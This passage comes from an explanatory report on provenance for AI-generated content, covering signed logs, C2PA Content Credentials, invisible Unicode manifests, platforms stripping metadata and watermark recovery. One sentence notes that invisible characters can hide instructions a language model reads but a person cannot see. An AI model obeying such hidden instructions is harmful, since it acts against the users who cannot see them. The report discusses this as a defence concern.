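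These figures do not measure influence, because Faizan and Alharthi switched off the influence test for the full run. Testing ten documents means generating eleven answers per question, which would have required more than 81,000 answers for the whole benchmark. They report influence for one example, which asks whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly said that both were American and cited the right two documents. According to the influence test, only one of those two documents influenced the answer, along with seven of the eight uncited documents.

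This example is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it looks. The average influence score was 0.97 out of 1. If that average covers all ten documents, even the lowest score must have been about 0.65 or higher, so removing the supposedly unimportant source also changed much of the output. ProvenAI sets the threshold at the median score for each question, unless that median is very low, and this is the only reason the source fell below it. The small model most likely reworded its answer whenever the set of documents changed. Because the score compares words, it cannot show whether the conclusion changed or only the wording did.

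The test can also miss influence. Suppose a document raises the model's probability of answering "yes" from 60% to 90%. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it says "yes" with or without the document, and the score is zero. Faizan and Alharthi acknowledge this and would prefer to compare the probabilities directly, but their software did not provide them.

The distinction is still useful and affects what a system should record. If an agent read ten documents for the memo and cited two, a list of citations would omit eight that may have shaped the text. A log of all ten is easy to keep. It would not show which documents mattered, but it would let someone run the removal test later if they had also saved the documents and could still use the same model with the same settings.

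### Signed logs or marks in the text

An ordinary log is the more obvious way to record what several agents did. Each time an agent runs, the system signs an entry like the contractor's translation statement and also saves the full instructions, documents and output. For the automated memo, the log could show that the budget agent invented a cost and the final agent repeated it. It could also show that an agent deleted a warning, which marks cannot show.

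| | Signed log | Marks in the text |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A system that records every step, and someone who keeps the log | Control over how each model picks its words, and a register of secret keys |
| What it can show | Inputs, outputs, deletions, model versions and the order of work | Which agent probably generated each longer passage |
| Who can check it | Anyone with the log and the signers' public keys | Someone with the agents' secret keys |
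| What defeats it | Losing the log, leaving out a step, or losing the link to the text | Heavy rewriting, very short passages, or stolen keys |
| Main cost | Storage and the risk of exposing confidential material | Setting up every agent, and possibly some loss of quality |

Marks have the advantage of staying with the text when someone pastes it into an email. Changing one apostrophe broke the link between the contractor's passage in the original memo and the translation record, but such a change would barely affect a mark spread over 400 tokens. Nian and colleagues also designed their method for agents run by different organisations, which may be unwilling to share their logs.

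Confidentiality is a weaker objection to logs than it seems, because an organisation can share only signed hashes, as the contractor could with the translation, and reveal the full entries if there is a dispute. It would still have to store sensitive material securely, and if it deleted the full entries, the hashes alone would be of little use in working out what had gone wrong.

Marks are also harder to adopt when a company doesn't run the model itself. In their experiment, Nian and colleagues could change Llama's token scores because they ran the model themselves. A company that uses a closed model through an API generally cannot do this for every token, so the provider would have to add a separate mark for each of the company's agents. The company can log its requests and the answers without the provider's help.

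In implicit execution tracing, the key that lets an auditor detect an agent's mark also lets the auditor imitate it. An outside critic would therefore have to trust the auditor's result, whereas the critic could check a signed log entry independently, because the public key that verifies a signature cannot create one.

An organisation that runs its own agents should therefore start with logs, and add marks if its text often leaves the system without those logs. For example, if someone sent the agency an unlabelled paragraph from an old memo, a mark could suggest that the budget agent wrote it, and the agency could then search that agent's log for the exact wording.

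## Content Credentials: signed edit histories for media and text

A signed log usually stays with the organisation that made it, so someone who receives only the finished document has to ask for the log. Content Credentials put the signed record inside the file, and each program that edits the file can add to it. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. People mostly use it for photographs, video and AI-generated images, but it also covers PDFs and, since version 2.3 in January 2026, plain text.

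C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification describes an opt-in system in which each change to a file adds to its history and leaves the earlier history in place. The system uses mostly existing technology because its designers wanted companies to be able to adopt it easily (C2PA, 2025). For example, signers identify themselves with X.509 certificates, which websites also use to prove their identity to browsers.

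### What a manifest contains

A manifest is the signed record for one version of a file. C2PA's July 2026 white paper, *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content*, describes its parts. The program making the record first writes assertions, which are individual statements about the file, such as how someone edited it. It then lists the assertions' hashes in a summary called the claim and signs the claim. If someone later changes an assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If they also change the claim to match, the signature check fails.

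Every standard manifest must include exactly one hard binding, an assertion that ties the record to the file's content by a hash. The manifest usually sits inside the file, and a file can't contain a hash of itself, so the program leaves the manifest's bytes out of the calculation.

Another assertion lists the actions that produced this version. The list must include either `c2pa.created`, for a new file, or `c2pa.opened`, for an existing one. Later entries might record that someone cropped the picture or placed another one in it. An action can also include a time, the software's name and a source type, which is the main machine-readable sign of AI involvement. The source types come from a vocabulary kept by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

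| Source type | What it means |
|---|---|
| `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | A model made the content entirely, without existing media as a main input |
| `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` | A model added to, corrected or enhanced the content |
| `compositeSynthetic` | The content combines several elements, at least one of them AI-generated |
| `humanEdits` | A person made the changes |

The manifest lists earlier files as ingredients. The program records an ingredient as a parent if someone opened and edited it, as a component if someone placed it in a larger work, or as an input if it went into a model. When an ingredient has its own manifest, the program copies that manifest into the new file. A finished file can therefore contain several manifests, and people usually call this collection a Content Credential. If the file format has no room for the collection, it can go in a separate file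 beside the original.

### The memo's chart, from generator to PDF

Suppose every program that handles the funding memo's chart supports the standard. The colleague generates the chart, crops it, and puts a photograph of the project site next to it. The analyst then places the combined figure in the memo and exports a PDF.

| File | Actions | Ingredients | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `chart.png` | Created, entirely by a model | None | Image generator's company |
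| `chart-crop.png` | Opened, cropped | `chart.png`, as parent | Image editor's maker |
| `figure.jpg` | Opened, placed | `chart-crop.png`, as parent; `site-photo.jpg`, as component | Layout program's maker |
| `memo.pdf` | Created, placed | `figure.jpg`, as component | Agency's document server |

The photograph has a manifest too, which the camera signed when the colleague took the picture. Together, the ingredients form a tree.

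```
memo.pdf
  figure.jpg                (placed)
    chart-crop.png          (opened)
      chart.png             (opened)  made entirely by a model
    site-photo.jpg          (placed)  captured by a camera
```

A viewer that supports Content Credentials starts with the latest manifest. It computes the PDF's hash, checks the document server's signature, and looks for the issuer of the server's certificate on a list of issuers it trusts. It then works down through the earlier manifests. The official might first see a small icon, then a short notice that the memo contains AI-generated content, and finally the tree, with the name of the image generator. Without such a viewer, the official would see an ordinary PDF.

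The tree lists the older files, but the viewer can only partly check them. It can verify that the image generator's company signed a manifest for `chart.png`, because the PDF contains a copy of that manifest. But it can't compare the hash in that manifest with the original picture, because the PDF contains only the cropped version. It has to rely on the image editor, which checked the original when the colleague opened it and recorded the result. If the editor had a bug, or someone had tampered with it, the generator's genuine signature could be attached to a different chart.

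From this history, the official could learn whether a model was involved and which product was used, but not whether the bars match the budget. The standard also lets a program record the prompt as an input. If the prompt listed the project's costs, the official could compare those figures with the bars and the budget. The same mechanism can store reference images, the random seed and other settings. However, few colleagues would want every prompt attached to an official memo, and C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information and tells developers to get the prompt author's consent.

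### Naming the model and locating its changes

The source type shows that a model took part, but not which one. The standard's AI-disclosure assertion can identify the model. Only the type of model is required, but the assertion can also include the model's name, a link that identifies it, the subject area of scientific content, and the level of human oversight. The assertion always accompanies an action or an ingredient, so a viewer can tell which step the model performed.

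The white paper's sample value for human oversight is `prompt_guided`, meaning a person directed the model with a prompt. This would be accurate for the chart, but it wouldn't show the official that anyone had checked the result. C2PA is also loose about how to fill in the compulsory model type field. One of its examples uses "diffusion", a method of generating images, and another uses a long code for a software library. A program that sorted files by model type would have to handle both.

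The white paper's examples also use the source types inconsistently. One example shows a model enhancing an existing file and labels the action `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`, the value for content that a model made entirely. Another shows a model removing a tree from a picture and uses the composite value. A viewer that displayed only these labels, without the rest of the action, could describe a lightly enhanced photograph as wholly AI-generated. The inconsistency matters more because developers will probably copy the examples.

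A manifest can also record where in the file the model made its changes. An action can list one or more of these places, which the standard calls regions of interest. In an image, a region is a rectangle, circle or polygon. In audio or video, it can be a period of time. For example, a manifest could record that a model replaced a speaker's face in one part of the frame between seconds 32.5 and 47.

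PDFs are the most useful case for the memo. Many PDFs contain tags that mark headings, sections and paragraphs, and a region can refer to these. C2PA gives an example in which an AI writing assistant generated paragraphs 3 to 5 of the first section:

```
from:  /Document/Sect[1]/P[3]
to:    /Document/Sect[1]/P[5]
```

If the PDF has no tags, the region can be a rectangle on a numbered page. In the memo, a region could mark the contractor's passage as translated by a model and leave the surrounding paragraphs unmarked. This is much more precise than a label on the cover and more reliable than a detector, provided the program can identify which paragraphs to mark. A word processor can do this if it has just inserted the model's answer itself, but not if the analyst pasted the same answer from an email.

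Regions are easy to get wrong after further editing. Suppose a manifest marks an AI-generated object that begins 42% of the way across an image, and someone crops away the left-hand fifth. The object now begins 27.5% of the way across, because (42 − 20) / 80 = 0.275. A viewer that drew the old region on the cropped image would highlight the wrong place, so an editing program has to recalculate the region or leave it out. C2PA lets programs leave out regions they can't record precisely, and the manifest remains valid. A paragraph with no region may therefore be human-written, or may have come from a tool that doesn't track regions.

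### When one tool leaves out the manifest

The chart's history was complete only because four programs and a camera all supported the standard. Even a single company may sign some of its output and not the rest. Williams (2026) reports in *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata* that the French AI company Mistral adds signed metadata by default in its Vibe app, where the file format allows it. In Studio and the API, which businesses use to build their own products, customers have to turn it on. Even in Vibe, Mistral does not mark the output of its speech transcription models, so the transcript of an interview like the analyst's would have no record.

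If the chart came from a generator that writes no manifest, the image editor could still start a history from that point by listing the chart as an ingredient of unknown origin. A viewer would report this without treating it as an error. If the editor had called the generator itself, it could add the source type to the ingredient, so the official would still learn that a model made the chart. The evidence would be weaker, because the editor's maker would be vouching for what another company's software did. A program may also use this method to summarise a long history, but the official then gets the summary without the original manifests.

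A break in the middle of the edit history is harder to notice. The image editor could handle the generator's manifest in several ways when it saves the cropped chart.

| What the image editor does | What a viewer finds in the cropped chart |
|---|---|
| Keeps the old manifest as an ingredient and signs a new one | The full history |
| Saves the picture without any manifest | No history |
| Copies the old manifest across unchanged | A hash that doesn't match the picture |

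The hash mismatch in the last row looks the same as deliberate tampering, even though the colleague only cropped a picture. The picture with no history in the second row looks the same as one from a tool that has never supported Content Credentials. Someone who wants to hide a chart's origin would therefore remove the manifest, which leaves no sign, while an honest person with outdated software might trigger a warning.

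The steps after the break still work normally. The layout program could open the cropped chart, find no manifest, and sign a valid one for the combined figure. The official would see a trusted signature on the memo and a camera's signature on the photograph, next to a chart of unknown origin. That could easily make the chart look more trustworthy than if the memo had no credentials at all.

Some software makers try to keep manifests from being lost. In *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*, Li (2026) notes that Paint saves AI-generated images only as PNG, JPEG, GIF or Paint's own format, all of which can keep the manifest. However, many online platforms remove manifests when people upload files. Viewers can sometimes use a watermark or content fingerprint, which the standard calls a soft binding, to find a stored copy of the manifest.

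### Hiding a manifest in plain text

A JPEG or PDF has space for data that readers don't see, but plain text, such as a `.txt` file or a chat message, consists only of characters. Version 2.3 of the standard therefore encodes the manifest as invisible characters.

Content Credentials for text use variation selectors, which are part of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character computers use. A variation selector follows another character and specifies how it should look, such as whether a heart appears as a coloured emoji or a black symbol. There are 256 selectors, one for each possible value of a byte, the basic unit of a computer file, so each byte of the manifest can become one selector. The program adds the resulting string to the text, normally at the end. A checker reads the manifest by converting the selectors back into bytes, then compares the hash with the visible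 text.

Someone who copies the whole text into an email takes the manifest along without noticing it, which is the method's main attraction. The cost is a lot of invisible text. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode, 16 of the selectors take up three bytes each and the other 240 take up four. If all byte values are equally common, the average is

$$\frac{16\times 3+240\times 4}{256}\approx 3.94.$$

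A manifest of 5,000 bytes would therefore add 5,000 invisible characters and nearly 20,000 bytes. The contractor's 400-token passage has perhaps 1,800 visible characters. With the manifest added, an online form with a 4,000-character limit might reject the passage, and the contractor would not know why.

### The dispute with Unicode

Unicode's maintainers had not approved this use of their characters. In January 2026, Constable and Hadley's *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (2026) brought it to the Unicode Technical Committee, which decides what goes into the standard. They pointed out that C2PA used valid characters in a way that broke Unicode's rules. The rules allow a variation selector only after a character whose appearance it can change, and a string of 5,000 selectors does not change any character's appearance.

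Constable and Hadley also doubted that metadata should go in invisible characters. The committee had recently considered a proposal for two new control characters to mark AI text, and had generally agreed that such information belongs in a structured format like HTML or PDF. Unicode had tried invisible characters for similar purposes before, such as marking the language of a text, but abandoned them because they can disrupt searching and display. Constable and Hadley conceded that C2PA had designed its method to avoid most of that disruption. They suspected that some of the urgency came from the EU's AI Act, which requires machine-readable marking of AI-generated text.

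Constable and Hadley's document made no specific proposal. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026), the committee discussed fragility, security and conformance at length, then recommended a formal liaison with C2PA. A C2PA representative at the meeting replied that the coalition read the Unicode standard as permitting its method. That reading had some basis, since Constable and Hadley had themselves noted that the relevant chapter did not explicitly mention conformance. In response, the committee set out to clarify the rules.

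In March, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), members of Unicode's properties and algorithms group, suggested going further in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*. They proposed that software should display any misplaced selector as a missing character, typically an empty box. They wanted to guard against prompt injection, since invisible characters can hide instructions that a person can't see but a language model will read. Under this proposal, the contractor's passage would end in thousands of empty boxes. A writer would surely delete them, which would also delete the manifest.

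The committee decided in July to add notes to Unicode 18.0, planned for September 2026. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Draft Minutes of UTC Meeting 188* (2026), the notes make it non-conformant to interpret misplaced selectors in ways the standard doesn't sanction, which C2PA's method requires a checker to do. Unicode can't stop software from ignoring its rules, so people can still use the method. But the decision gives developers of text editors, databases and AI products a good reason to strip the characters out, and Peter Constable told the meeting that some might do so for security.

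Constable also told the meeting that the EU's code of practice on marking AI content explicitly rules out embedding metadata in plain text, and relies on watermarks in the visible words for longer passages. This removes much of the legal motive for the method, although another participant reported that some C2PA users wanted to mark plain text regardless of the EU's rules. Unicode's critics have the stronger case. The most carefully secured systems will tend to remove characters that look like an attack, and the provenance record with them, yet these are the systems where people would most like to rely on that record.

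### Marking one paragraph in a longer text

Even if every program preserved the invisible characters, they would be a poor way to mark one paragraph of the memo. The hard binding covers the text the signer had at the time. If the analyst pasted the contractor's signed passage into the memo, a checker could find the manifest but would hash the whole memo and get a mismatch. Verifying the passage would require guessing where it began and testing that part alone.

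If someone copies a paragraph from the middle of a signed text, the copy has no edit history, because the manifest stays at the end of the original.

A manifest for the finished memo could instead use a region of interest to point to the paragraph. But C2PA describes textual regions as a feature for structured formats, and its examples rely on a PDF's tags or page coordinates, which a plain text file lacks. Whoever signed the memo would also have to know which paragraph came from the contractor. For an agency that wants to record the source of individual paragraphs, a tagged PDF is a much better choice than plain text.

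### What Nikon's signatures proved

*Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the signature on a manifest normally comes from the vendor of the hardware or software that created the manifest, not from the person who made the file. Trusting a photograph from a signing camera therefore means trusting the camera maker's assurance that the camera works properly.

In August 2025, Nikon released an update that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. A photographer soon got around it using the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture and can start from an image already on the memory card. The photographer loaded an image from a camera that had no signing function and combined it with a new exposure, and the Z6 III signed the result as its own photograph. It could have signed an AI-generated image in the same way, if the image was in the right format.

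In September Nikon suspended the service that issued the certificates, and it revoked all the certificates that it had issued.

The certificate was genuine, and the hash matched the picture, so nobody had altered the file after the camera signed it. But the signature falsely implied that the whole scene had been in front of that camera's lens. TanStack's build records failed in much the same way, because a legitimate service signed a product without detecting that someone had tampered with its inputs.

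Revocation meant that photographers who had done nothing wrong lost the benefit of their signatures, because the camera had signed honest and doctored photographs in the same way and viewers could not tell them apart by signature. Revocation also works only if the viewer checks for revoked certificates. Someone who had verified a picture in August would not learn of the problem unless they checked again.

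Even if the camera were fixed, someone could use the simpler trick of photographing an AI-generated picture on a good screen. The camera would correctly record that it had captured an image, and a viewer would need other evidence, such as the recorded focus distance, to tell that the subject was a screen.

A valid signature on the memo would show that the file has not changed since a particular company's software signed it, as long as the signing key was safe. Whether the edit history is complete depends on that software. If the colleague generated the chart, took a screenshot and opened the screenshot in the layout program, the manifest would contain no record of a model.

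### Identity, redaction and the objection from WITNESS

A detailed history can endanger the person who made the file. WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to document human-rights abuses, has raised this objection since before C2PA existed. *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*, its 2019 report on tools for verifying media, warned that records of time, place and device could expose people who film the police or the army. It also warned that if editors and courts come to expect a signed history, nobody may believe a witness who lacks one because they have an old phone or good reason to stay anonymous.

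WITNESS argues that provenance systems should record how someone made a piece of media but not require them to reveal their identity. It later took part in C2PA's work on threats and harms, so the standard's treatment of identity is partly a response to WITNESS's concerns.

C2PA does not require a manifest to name the author. A person who wants credit can add an identity assertion, which *Identity Assertion* describes as a way to prove control of a digital identity and state one's role in making the file. The official could then see that the colleague, as well as the image editor's maker, vouched for the chart. Anyone who doesn't want credit can omit the assertion, and the vendor's signature remains valid.

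The standard also allows redaction. A program that uses a file as an ingredient can remove certain assertions from the file's old manifest, such as where a photograph was taken. The new manifest records the removal and the type of assertion removed, so readers can see that something is missing and the earlier signature can still pass. A newsroom could use this to publish a protester's video without its location. The list of actions has to stay, because the history would be of little use without it.

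These answers deal reasonably well with information that people know is there, but less well with information they forget. For example, a manifest may include a small preview of each ingredient. If the colleague cropped the chart to remove a confidential salary, the preview of the uncropped version could still show the salary to anyone who opened the history. Redaction would remove the preview from later versions, but not from copies the colleague had already sent.

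Leaving out a name does not guarantee anonymity either. If each camera has its own certificate, someone could link all the photographs from one camera, and a single photograph published under the owner's name would connect the owner to the rest. Identifiers can also sit outside the manifest. Li found that Paint sends the user's prompt to a Microsoft server for moderation, even on computers that generate the picture locally. The server returns a unique identifier, which Paint hides in the pixels. Li did not show that Microsoft uses the identifier to trace anyone, but it remains in the picture even if the user deletes the manifest or turns off Paint's visible watermark.

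Social pressure is the hardest concern for a technical standard to address. C2PA can make identity optional in the file format, but a government could still require it by law, and a news agency could refuse to buy footage without it. WITNESS is right that an optional field offers little protection against someone with the power to require it.

### Files without credentials

Content Credentials link signed statements through hashes, as software build attestations do. They are more convenient in one respect, because the file carries its ancestors' manifests. A build verifier often has to fetch attestations from a registry or a public log.

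The main difference is that an installer can refuse a package when the record is missing, while a PDF viewer opens the file anyway. As a result, a contributor who omits the manifest usually isn't inconvenienced, and a toolmaker that never supports the standard loses few customers.

C2PA expects some platforms to check incoming files against a policy, and an organisation can do the same for a narrower class of files. The agency's grants system, for example, could check figures in funding memos. It might accept a chart only with its underlying data or a manifest, and require a named reviewer whenever the manifest included an AI source type. The system would then return the colleague's bar chart with a request for the data, which the colleague could supply in a few minutes.

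## How platforms and file conversions remove provenance data

The colleague's bar chart could reach the grants system without a manifest even if the image generator had signed the chart. Most of these losses are side effects of ordinary file handling, and the person sharing the file usually sees no warning.

### How a file loses its manifest

When someone uploads a picture or video, the platform usually decodes and recompresses it so it loads quickly on a phone. The copy looks the same but consists of different bytes. C2PA tells developers that platforms whose software doesn't support manifests may routinely remove or corrupt them in this way.

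Resizing also changes the hash, for example when a website shrinks the chart from 2,000 by 1,200 pixels to 1,000 by 600. Pagano (2026), in *Drupal and C2PA*, tested this with an image from ChatGPT on Drupal, a widely used system for running websites. Drupal resizes images for every page, and this broke OpenAI's signature. An add-on that Pagano helps maintain can sign the smaller copy with the website's own certificate and list the original as an ingredient. The add-on could read OpenAI's signature only if the upload field had no maximum resolution, presumably because Drupal would otherwise shrink the image first.

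A format converter copies only the picture from one file to another unless its developers have added support for Content Credentials. Some publishers also strip metadata deliberately. C2PA suggests that anyone who needs smaller files replace the manifest with a link to an online copy.

A screenshot tool makes a new file from what is on the screen without opening the original file, so it has no manifest to copy. Copying and pasting a picture often loses the manifest too, because many programs put only the decoded picture on the clipboard. Copying a paragraph from a PDF copies the words and perhaps their formatting, but not the PDF's manifest.

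Exporting the memo from Word to PDF also changes the hash, so the exporting program has to sign a new manifest that lists the Word file as an ingredient. The same applies when someone merges two PDFs or compresses one to fit an email size limit.

### What happened to marked files on social media

In *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that its Content Credentials named OpenAI and disclosed the use of generative AI. They posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. None of the platforms kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed anything about the video's origin, and users had to open the description to find the words "Altered or synthetic content".

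Platforms process uploads automatically, so a platform that stripped provenance data from this clip probably stripped it from similar clips too, though a single video can't show how often this happens. The test is weaker evidence about still images, which were all that Meta and Pinterest had promised to label. TikTok and LinkedIn had promised to label AI video.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported a larger test the same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate for images, at 55%. TikTok labelled content from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

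In March 2026 Indicator published a second audit, using more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Part of the improvement may have come from Google's generators, which had become more consistent about adding Content Credentials.

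According to IPTC, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, so all their misses involved Google or Meta tools. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to images and videos from meta.ai, so a platform that looked only for a manifest would not have found one. If a third of the test items came from each company, a platform could score 67% by labelling everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta.

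Indicator counted labels, while the Post also checked whether the credentials were still there. A platform can read a manifest and display a label on its page, but give users a file without the manifest. If the colleague downloaded a labelled chart from LinkedIn and put it in the memo, the chart in the memo would not have the label. Conversely, Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that some platforms read the credentials for internal purposes without showing them to users.

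### Changes since the first tests

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), shows how several platforms displayed an image signed in February 2026. LinkedIn showed the Content Credentials icon automatically. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the uploader had chosen to add an AI label.

YouTube has since come to rely less on uploaders to disclose AI content. Satish M (2026) reports in *AI Labels Everywhere* that during 2026 YouTube made its labels more prominent and began automatically labelling some photorealistic AI content that uploaders had not disclosed. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July and says it has labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-generated, according to the marketing site Make Influence. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many AI videos TikTok missed.

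Ads still seem to disclose AI use very rarely. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports a count by Resemble AI, which sells detection software. Resemble checked Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands and flagged about one file in 11 as containing AI media. Even if half the flags were wrong, only about 0.1% of the correctly flagged files would have disclosed AI use. The count can't show whether the advertisers never marked the files or Meta removed the marks.

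These changes mostly concern labels. They do not show whether the platforms now leave manifests in the files people download. A California law is due to require large platforms to leave manifests in place from January 2027, where technically feasible.

### Recovering a manifest through a soft binding

If someone stored a copy of the manifest, a viewer may be able to recover it through a soft binding.

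1. The image generator hides an identifier in the chart's pixels as a watermark and records the identifier in the manifest. It signs the manifest and stores a copy in an online repository.
2. A platform re-encodes the chart and drops the manifest from the file.
3. The official's viewer finds no manifest and looks for a watermark. It needs software for the right kind, which it may find through C2PA's public list of methods.
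4. The viewer extracts the identifier and sends it to the repository, which returns any matching manifests.
5. The viewer or the official checks that the recovered manifest belongs to this chart.

A watermark can hold very little data, so the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes hiding only a short identifier and an indication of where to find the manifest.

If there is no watermark, the viewer can use a content fingerprint computed from the picture itself. A simple version shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid and records whether each square is brighter than average, giving 64 bits. A resized copy produces nearly the same bits, so the repository looks for stored fingerprints that differ in only a few bits. This works only if someone stored the original's fingerprint beforehand.

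C2PA expects software vendors, groups of news organisations and individual companies to run their own repositories, and there is no central one. For example, Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* describes the company's lookup service for images with its TrustMark watermark. The viewer also has to know which repository to query. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials* describes a demonstration in which one browser extension read watermarks from both Adobe and Digimarc, another watermarking company, and fetched the credentials.

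Someone has to keep each repository running for as long as people need its records. If the agency keeps grant files for ten years, the company that runs the image generator's repository has to keep the manifests for those files just as long. C2PA's current specification lets a repository issue a receipt for each manifest it accepts. A receipt could prove that a lost record had existed, but couldn't restore it.

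Recovery also creates privacy risks. A lookup can reveal to the repository's operator which picture a reader is checking, so C2PA recommends getting the reader's consent. The reader's own device can compute the fingerprint to avoid uploading the whole picture. A soft binding can also lead readers to an earlier manifest that still contains sensitive details the author removed from a later one.

### What happens on a false match

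A false match attaches a correctly signed history to the wrong picture. The official might read that a named designer drew the chart by hand, when that designer had drawn a different chart.

Fingerprints are especially prone to false matches because they ignore small differences between images. If a repository held 10 million fingerprints and an unrelated picture had a one-in-a-million chance of matching each, a search would return ten wrong candidates on average. Office charts may produce more false matches than photographs because many have a white background and a row of blue bars.

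Someone may be able to transfer a watermark from one picture to another, even if its identifier is unique. C2PA suggests storing a fingerprint in the manifest as a second check. If the fingerprint doesn't match the picture, the picture has changed or the manifest belongs to something else.

C2PA forbids developers from using a soft binding in place of the manifest's hash. It also recommends verifying each match, for example by having a person compare the picture with a thumbnail in the manifest. The official would probably notice an entirely different chart this way, but could easily miss a bar that someone had made 5% taller.

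### Which results Microsoft considers reliable

Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get after errors or attacks, and rated 20 of them as ones in which the checker should have high confidence. They assumed that the maker had used a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint, linked all three in its databases, and signed the file in a secure data centre.

| What the checker finds | Combinations | Confidence |
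|---|---|---|
| The attached manifest's hash matches the file | 16 | High |
| The watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches | 4 | High |
| The watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash does not match | 10 | Low |
| The fingerprint matches, but the watermark leads to no stored manifest | 18 | Lowest |
| Neither the watermark nor the fingerprint gives a usable match | 12 | Provenance cannot be asserted |

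These counts are not frequencies. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no provenance record at all until more toolmakers adopt Content Credentials.

The hash requirement greatly limits what watermarks can recover from social media. Re-encoding or resizing changes the hash, so a chart downloaded from a typical platform would get a low rating even if its watermark led to the right manifest. To get a high rating, the file would have to lose its manifest without any change to the bytes that the hash covers.

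Young and colleagues at Microsoft suggest that public checking tools show only high-confidence results, or at least clearly separate them from the rest, and leave weaker evidence to forensic investigators. C2PA's guidance, by contrast, gives the example of an ordinary news reader who recovers the manifest of a photo that a platform has resized, then compares the two pictures by eye. A tool that showed only high-confidence results would not show that reader the recovered manifest.

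Microsoft's caution makes sense for a news feed, where few people will investigate further. It seems excessive for the official, who could use a low-confidence match to identify the likely generator and then ask the colleague for the original file. If the original still had its manifest, its hash would be much stronger evidence.

Signed statements can be false even when the rating is high. Young and colleagues warn that these statements are less reliable when an ordinary PC creates and signs the manifest, because the PC's owner can alter the software.

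### How an accurate AI mark can mislead

Losing part of a record can be worse than losing all of it. Suppose the colleague uses an AI eraser to remove a litter bin from the photograph of the project site. The editing program correctly records that a model changed one small area, and adds a watermark. If the official had the full manifest, they could see the original photograph and the edited area, and would probably conclude that the edit didn't matter.

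If a platform then removes the manifest, a checker might read the watermark and report only that the photograph is "AI-generated or modified". An opponent of the grant could use this to dismiss a real photograph of the site. Young and colleagues describe people doing this deliberately to discredit authentic pictures, but honest users can cause the same confusion because some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without their users realising.

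An AI-generated picture can also carry a false signed claim that a camera took it, as could have happened with Nikon's camera. A checker may catch this if it knows that someone stole the signing certificate.

To reduce both problems, Young and colleagues recommend showing where edits occurred, with thumbnails of the source images where possible. They also want platforms to let users download the complete manifest. A short "AI" label in a feed would then do less harm, because anyone with doubts could check what the model had changed.

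### Applying this to office documents

Tests on office documents are scarce. Young and colleagues note that Office files and PDFs can hold manifests, but their ratings cover only images, audio and video.

A watermark probably has the best chance of surviving in the memo's chart. The word processor may reduce the picture's resolution, and the PDF export may compress it again, but good watermarks can survive such changes. However, Young and colleagues say that robust watermarking methods are lacking for black-and-white images, which could affect simple line charts and black-and-white scans of whole pages. Adding more watermarks also increases detection errors, which could be a problem if every program in the toolchain added its own.

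Fingerprints are less suited to composite documents. They can recognise a file that looks similar as a whole, but not one component inside a different file. A fingerprint of a memo page would probably not lead to the chart's manifest unless someone cropped the page to the chart first.

An earlier version of C2PA's lookup specification already accepted PDF and text files, so the official could in principle submit the whole memo. But a fingerprint that still matched after a new export might also match after someone changed the grant amount from 50,000 to 80,000, since that alters only one character out of about 18,000. The text would have no soft binding unless someone had stored its fingerprint or the model had watermarked its wording.

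An agency could avoid some of these problems by running its own repository. C2PA gives the example of a broadcaster whose older equipment removes manifests. The broadcaster watermarks each video before it passes through the equipment, then uses the watermark to recover the manifest and adds it to a new one, which also records the gap. The agency could do the same for figures that pass through its word processor.

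A printed reference number might work better for whole documents than anything hidden. The agency could put the number on every page and store the signed PDF under that number. The number would survive printing, scanning and most conversions. Anyone could copy it onto a different memo, so the official would still have to compare the memo with the stored version.

None of these tests measured how often a manifest survives when someone pastes a chart into Word, exports the document to PDF or opens it in another company's word processor. They also did not measure how often a soft binding recovers the right record, or a wrong one, from an office document. An agency could test manifest survival in its own software by running a few signed files through each common conversion and checking whether the manifests remain. Software usually treats files of the same type alike, so even a small test should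 reveal most of the steps that remove manifests.

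## Text watermarks in Claude and ChatGPT

When someone copies a paragraph out of a PDF, the manifest is lost, but a watermark in the choice of words stays in the copied text. Google has marked Gemini's text this way since 2024. Anthropic began marking Claude's text in August 2026, and OpenAI announced a mark for ChatGPT in October, both in response to the EU AI Act. These watermarks show only that a particular company's models were probably involved, unlike the marks that Nian and colleagues designed to tell agents apart.

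### How a key settles the choice of a word

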